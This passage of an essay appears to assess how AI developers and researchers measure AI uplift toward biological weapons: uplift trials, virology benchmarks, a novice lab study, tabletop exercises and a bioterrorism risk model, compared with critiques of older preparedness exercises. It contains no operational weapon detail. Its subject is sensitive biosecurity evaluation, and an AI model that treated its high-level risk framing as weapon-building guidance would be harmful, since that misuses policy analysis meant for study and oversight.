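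Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. In its trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, which had only basic internet resources. The groups had eight to ten people each, hired through two contractors, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Deloitte, the consulting firm whose analysts had also built the epidemic model for the Munich exercise, graded the plans against a detailed rubric of key steps in acquiring a weapon. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose 2024 trial had tested an older model.

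A ratio of 2.53 doesn't show how good the plans were, because scores of 10 and 25 percent would give about the same ratio as scores of 35 and 89 percent. We can infer only that the control group averaged below 40 percent, since no score can exceed 100 percent. The ratio also doesn't mean that an attack became 2.53 times as likely to succeed. The participants only had to write the plan, and an attacker would still have to obtain the materials and make them into a weapon.

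Anthropic has since used similar trials for later stages. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview included an uplift trial on virology protocols, the written instructions for laboratory work. The summary *RSP Evaluations* reports average scores ranging from 0.27 out of 1 for the control group to 0.68 for people using the model as an agent that could carry out tasks by itself. The ratio is again about 2.5, but this is a coincidence because the two trials scored different things.

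The graders also counted critical failures, which averaged 4.3 for people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The count is useful because a protocol that is mostly right can earn a high score despite one serious error.

### Scoring answers

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers also question the model directly. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is one of the most widely used benchmarks. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, 172 of which include an image. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. That model's developers used only the 107 questions without images,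 so their result isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

In the autumn of 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The model scored about 61 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It scored about the same on a revised version of the test designed to make shortcuts harder, which suggests it did not do well merely by exploiting badly written questions. Each expert answered only a subset of the questions, chosen for them. If these matched their specialities, the selection should have helped the experts, which makes the model's lead impressive.

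But the model's lead is in answering questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice might not know enough to ask such questions, or to notice when the answer is wrong, which it is 39 percent of the time. SecureBio also left out any questions the model refused to answer, so the score measures what the model knows. A member of the public using the model with its safeguards on would get less help.

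A scenario can influence which subjects a benchmark covers. Biosecurity experts selected the pathogens for a related set of questions, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, based on their potential use in weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on that test but worse on two others, which covered molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio found no step change in the model's abilities.

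Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* observed that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks, though the Virology Capabilities Test was an exception at the time. Once every new model answers nearly every question correctly, developers can't use the scores to tell which model is more capable.

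### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people with practical work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

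The participants worked on five tasks that together simulated making a virus, using a harmless one. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and in using AI. The AI training came before the groups were assigned. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI summaries in search engines for the other group, but four of its members admitted to occasionally using AI.

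The researchers took more care than most to keep their expectations from influencing the result. They registered the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, but before they learned who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on the design, but it had no authority over the trial.

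The table compares the result with what people had expected.

| Completed the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |

### What the null result can exclude

The AI group did slightly worse, but with only nine successes in total, the difference means very little. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 percent confidence interval around the ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios that would fit the data reasonably well. If 6.6 percent of novices can finish with the internet alone, the trial is compatible with AI cutting that to 1.6 percent or raising it to 17 percent.

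The trial therefore can't rule out that AI doubled the novices' chance of success, as the forecasters had expected, though it counts against a tripling, which lies outside the interval. The forecasters also overestimated how often novices would succeed. If 27 percent of people with AI could complete the core tasks, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, but only four did. That low number is somewhat reassuring about novices, but the lack of a significant difference between the groups is not.

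Hong and colleagues had planned for a large effect and a much higher success rate than they observed. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing), a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. That is more than four times as many as they had, and each person needs a place in a laboratory for eight weeks.

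Other results from the trial favour AI. In the cell culture task, keeping living cells growing, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Because the researchers compared the groups on several tasks and in more than one way, a single favourable result could be due to chance.

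The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps come in sequence and a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at the later steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Taken together, I think these results most likely reflect a modest benefit, though the main outcome doesn't establish one.

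Real attackers would face different conditions. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. But an attacker could spend more than eight weeks on the work and ask an expert for help. The participants also varied in how well they used AI. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though much of the work involved judging things by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

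The study used models available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was released on 7 August, with about two weeks of the study left. By December 2026 all of these models were more than a year old and developers had released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### The tests of late 2026

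Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to help people with basic training, so its newer tests focus on experts. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams of specialists had 16 hours to work on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

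Both results depend on people's estimates of how the work would have gone without AI. In the Massachusetts trial, people's beliefs about AI's effect were not very reliable. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI grew less confident that it did. The experts in the newer test may be better judges, since they know how long their own work normally takes.

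A finished report can also be a poor one, and no team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The system card describes the model as poor at judging which ideas are new and which technical details matter. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below the company's higher threshold for biological danger.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2, several of which are only distantly related to any particular attack. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers. In another, the model invents new methods for computational biology. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity might open up dangerous lines of research that nobody can foresee. This possibilistic argument for running the test makes the score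 hard to interpret, because a model that is good at discovering medicines should also do well.

A third test, by Sequitur Research, simulated several weeks of laboratory work. The model had to plan and run experiments on three harmless organisms, recover from its mistakes and interpret the data without human guidance. The designers assumed a well-equipped, advanced laboratory, which few terrorists would have. They also had not decided what result would be alarming: "We do not yet have an indicative threshold". Without a threshold, evaluators can use the test to track improvement between models but not to determine whether a model is dangerous.

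OpenAI also invited two leading pandemic scientists to see whether the model would suggest new biological threats. They made short, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might when looking for ideas. The experts concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. That is mildly reassuring, but two people can try only so many approaches. OpenAI published no details because they might help an attacker, so outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust, as they did with the virus in Clade X. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

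### Tabletop exercises about AI

In the Munich exercise, the invented virus infected more than 850 million people, and the organisers assumed that AI had helped to make it. The ten exercises in *Infinite Potential* were based on the same assumption. The Munich players had no AI model to try out, and no second group faced attackers without AI.

The Munich exercise would have run in exactly the same way even if AI were useless for making the virus. The players would also have faced much the same epidemic if a skilled scientist had engineered the virus without AI, as in Clade X. The AI tools mattered mainly for the discussion of prevention, which included whether governments and companies should restrict them.

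After the exercise, NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* called the scenario "a plausible near-term risk", although the discussion had not tested whether it was. The results of an uplift study, by contrast, can contradict its designers' expectations, as they did in Massachusetts, where so few novices finished.

The exercises cover things that the measurements leave out. In Munich the players had to decide what governments should do once people were dying, and Severance and colleagues drew governance recommendations from the discussion. A test of whether a model can help someone write a plan doesn't measure how many people an attack would kill or how quickly a government would notice it.

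The AI tests provide only the capabilities part of the threat assessment that Raymond Decker recommended to Congress. An uplift study can't show who intends to attack, because its participants are volunteers who have agreed to do the task.

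## Do the criticisms of exercises apply to the AI tests?

Critics of exercises such as Dark Winter say the organisers fix the outcome in advance, treat a possible attack as a probable one, assume a competent attacker, have a stake in the result and give an imagined threat official standing. The AI tests also start from imagined attacks, so any of these complaints might apply to them.

Lakoff, Anderson and Massumi wrote about drills, epidemics and the war on terror, so applying their arguments to AI tests is an inference. The tests also have their own critics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) examines how researchers designed the studies. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) draws on the history of weapons programmes. Neither relies on the theory of preparedness, but both reach some of its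 conclusions.

### Can the tests come out negative?

The players in Dark Winter and the Munich exercise about AI could not have prevented disaster. An uplift trial, by contrast, can find that AI makes no difference, and several have. Peppin and colleagues list three studies that compared a language model with the internet alone. RAND and OpenAI found no statistically significant gain, and Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't fully report whether it was significant. In the later Massachusetts trial, the people with AI did slightly worse.

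A fourth study on the list, by Soice and colleagues in 2023, had no comparison group. Three small groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots about planning an attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. The experiment could have shown that the chatbots were useless, but not that they were no better than a search engine. Anthropic's recent tests of expert teams have a milder version of this problem, because they rely on estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model.

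Some design choices make a reassuring result more likely. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model before Mythos 5.2, MCNAIR estimated that the human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model. The model might have scored higher with more resources.

The way a company defines its threshold can have a similar effect. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, an AI-generated summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a company needs evidence about nearly the whole path to a weapon before it can conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. One missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that it has not. Nobody can ethically test the whole path, so there will always be a doubtful step. The post proposes earlier warning levels, set in advance and tied to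 things a company can measure, such as how much time the model saves.

The complaint about a fixed outcome therefore applies well to the AI tabletop exercises but poorly to the controlled trials. Tests with the highest thresholds are probably biased towards finding too little danger, the opposite of Dark Winter's bias.

### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Anthropic's rules require these safeguards unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the capability threshold for them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says the worry was that the model might help a novice terrorist,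 someone like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, make a far more destructive weapon. He said only that "we can't rule it out".

This is possibilistic reasoning, and it resembles Dick Cheney's rule about a 1 percent chance, but Anthropic's response was much less drastic. It added filters for a narrow class of questions about weapons of mass destruction, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, whereas a government can't undo an invasion. Sunstein's argument for precautions that sacrifice little, even when a threat's probability is unknown, supports Anthropic's decision fairly well.

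Safeguards of this kind still have drawbacks. Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 passed many biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut these transfers by about 85 percent, and that users would notice the difference on everyday health and educational questions. The earlier filters had evidently caught many harmless questions. Too many false alarms can also discredit a safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the report of an expert roundtable, gives the example of BioWatch, the American system for detecting germs released in cities. Naturally occurring microbes repeatedly set it off, and officials came to trust it less.

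OpenAI calls its rules for dangerous capabilities a Preparedness Framework, but they only partly fit Lakoff's sense of preparedness. OpenAI tests a model and adds safeguards to prevent an attack, which is closer to what Anderson calls precaution. The testing still resembles preparedness because OpenAI looks for weaknesses to repair without first estimating how likely an attack is. This comparison is an inference from Lakoff's account of exercises.

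The same uncertainty can lead a company to conclude that a model is safe enough. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers helping well-resourced teams that are trying to make new kinds of weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He says the company gathers a lot of data "and then we vibe". He asks what score would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

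If nobody names that score beforehand, a company can decide that almost any result falls short. Massumi said that nothing in the present could disprove a felt threat. By extension, an assurance of safety without a stated limit is also hard to disprove. Anthropic's practical choices depend less on the verdict than this suggests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the version with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research must apply for access to the other.

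### From a test score to a number of deaths

Neither a score nor a threshold shows how likely an attack is. The most detailed attempt to estimate that likelihood is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation. It considers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic.

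Righetti sorts people by education, from biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience to those without a science degree. For each group, he estimates its size, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, and what share would try in a given year. He puts the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic at about 20 percent, and the number of deaths if it did at about 2.5 million. He multiplies these estimates to get the expected deaths per year. He bases them on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

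Righetti then changes some of the inputs to represent a more capable AI. In this scenario, AI enables another 10 in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science or a related subject to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people write attack plans that an expert panel would judge satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table gives the middle estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets, assuming no further safeguards.

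| | Baseline | With the more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year (reviewers) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

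If AI also helped people to discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths a year.

Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, which he says would count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. That is almost exactly at the threshold. The reviewers' middle estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths, or $50 billion at the same value per life, which is below it. Either figure would justify a filter that inconveniences some biologists. A hundredth of Righetti's figure, 120 deaths a year, might still justify a narrow filter, but probably not one that withheld useful medical help from millions of people.

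A trial result can now raise or lower an estimate of risk. At the upper end of the Massachusetts trial's confidence interval, AI would have raised the novices' success rate from 6.6 to about 17 percent, a gain of between 10 and 11 percentage points and just enough to reach Righetti's threshold. The trial therefore suggests that the models of mid-2025 had probably not crossed that threshold, although most of the participants were undergraduates and the virus was harmless. The result doesn't apply to the models of late 2026.

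The weakest input is the number of people who would try, which no test of an AI model can measure. Righetti puts it at roughly 0.3 per million a year among biologists with doctorates, and lower in the other groups. If only a tenth as many people tried, expected deaths would also fall to a tenth. Righetti also assumes that the rate would double in the two less specialised groups once AI could help them, so his model includes some people who would try only because AI could help them.

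History can't settle the matter either, because 25 years without such an epidemic would be unsurprising whether the annual risk were 1 percent or 0.15 percent. The chance of seeing none would be 78 percent in the first case and 96 percent in the second.

Leitenberg criticized the government's 2006 risk assessment for relying on experts' guesses about likelihood, and that criticism partly applies here too. But Righetti shows his uncertainty by giving a range, whereas Dark Winter's players were shown none. For the more capable AI, the top of his range is about 250 times the bottom, and readers can change the model's inputs online.

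### How much skill do the tests assume?

The AI tests examine part of the attackers' work, which Dark Winter skipped. Critics of the tests argue that most attackers would fail at the remaining work.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that since the 1980s people have expected each new biological technology to let amateurs make weapons. In her view, they overrate written instructions and underrate tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words. When the Soviet Union moved production of its anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff received detailed protocols and samples but could not make the weapon. Scientists from the institute that had designed it had to come and work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

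Some of this knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member, so it can disappear when the team breaks up. Secrecy also makes learning harder, because the measures that hide a programme keep its members from sharing what they know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks an AI model can't supply such knowledge, and that a novice would not notice the mistakes in its instructions. She also objects that most assessments cover only the first stage of making a weapon.

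Peppin and colleagues likewise want researchers to study the whole chain, including access to materials and laboratories. They found no study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages. They recommend paying more attention to AI models built specifically for biology than to general-purpose chatbots, though they found that the specialised tools of 2024 had serious limitations.

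These objections apply most strongly to written plans and question-and-answer tests. The Massachusetts trial partly addresses them because novices had to do laboratory work themselves, although the researchers supplied the materials. Hardly any of the novices finished, with or without AI, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

Her Soviet cases are also an imperfect comparison. The staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to produce a weapon for an army, whereas Righetti is concerned with a disease that would spread on its own. The staff also could not ask their documents questions. An AI model can respond to a description or photograph of a failed experiment, although many of the Massachusetts novices never uploaded an image.

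Defenders of the tests can also argue that the evidence goes out of date quickly. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in June 2025, one participant pointed out that research then influencing policy had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. The roundtable's report warns against assuming either that impressive answers mean real ability or that today's obstacles will last. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but said that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Models have improved a great deal since, so their paper is a better guide to what a sound test needs than to what current models can do.

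Some dangerous users may not be novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This case involves real users, unlike a test, but "could support" does not establish what they intended, and the account comes from Anthropic. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants policy to start from observations of what scientists actually do with AI rather than from the worst case. AI companies have records that could help, if they let outsiders study them.

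### Who has an interest in the result?

An AI company that tests its own product has a more direct financial interest in the outcome than the organisers of Dark Winter had. If it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to add expensive safeguards or restrict sales. But an alarming result could also make the model look impressive and the company look responsible. These incentives conflict, so they don't show which way a particular result is biased.

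The companies also write their own safety rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its published policy did not define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

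Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological weapons in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the new version covers only whether a model can replace scarce human expertise, not other ways it might help. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He expects companies to get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model has not technically crossed it. He would still prefer them to follow rules agreed in advance, since people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons to relax them.

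Outside testing would help. MCNAIR agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold, but noted that the biological and chemical judgment may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a version of the model for other risks before its release, but had not disclosed any outside assessment of biological and chemical risks. This criticism applies less to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio tested before release.

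Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes how Anthropic's own risk report disclosed that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months, and downgraded a verdict the company had reached in February. The disclosure makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's reports as advertising. The lapse also shows that a company can decide to add safeguards and then fail to apply them.

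The same contractors worked on several of the studies, as the same experts did on the exercises. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, worked on both the RAND and OpenAI trials. Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in April 2024, worked on Anthropic's trial and the Munich exercise. Consultants who work on a threat might benefit from finding one, but the RAND and OpenAI trials found no significant effect. The overlap may only mean that few people can do this work.

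Some of the critics have interests too. Peppin and Sara Hooker, their paper's first and last authors, worked at Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models, and another author worked at the AI company Mistral. Their advice to focus on specialised biological tools would suit companies that make general-purpose models. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and most of the other authors worked at universities or research institutes.

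### Does testing make the threat official?

An exercise can turn a vague worry into something officials feel obliged to act on. Securitization theorists would look for a similar effect when a company gives its model a high danger rating. These ratings can determine which questions the model will answer and who may use it. A company can introduce these restrictions for its own product without first persuading the public, unlike a minister asking for emergency powers.

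Peppin and colleagues trace the official concern to a burst of media reports, many featuring the heads of think tanks and technology companies, so the ratings did not start it. In 2023 a White House order mentioned biological threats and set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. RAND and OpenAI published their trial results the following year.

Test results can also support an official finding that a threat is absent. In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, concluded that language models did not at that time significantly increase the risk of someone making a biological weapon. The Dark Winter exercise could hardly have led to such a conclusion. Critics of exercises could reply that the reassurance is temporary, because each new model is tested again and most are more capable than the last.

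Yong-Bee Lim, a biosecurity researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, makes an argument close to the older criticism in a paper for the roundtable. Lim links exaggerated claims about new technology to "feast-and-famine" cycles, and argues instead for sustained work on disease surveillance and AI safety assessments. American biodefence went through such a cycle after 2001. Lim's paper is about how experts describe the risk and does not measure whether AI tests changed anyone's beliefs.

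The most serious possibility is that the ratings encourage an attacker. Al-Zawahiri's memo shows that public warnings can draw a terrorist's attention to a weapon, and a company issues such a warning when it announces that its model might help novices. But this inference rests on a single memo from 1999, and a terrorist in 2026 could easily think of asking an AI model without reading a safety report. If a published rating did give somebody the idea, the evidence might be in that person's conversations with the model.
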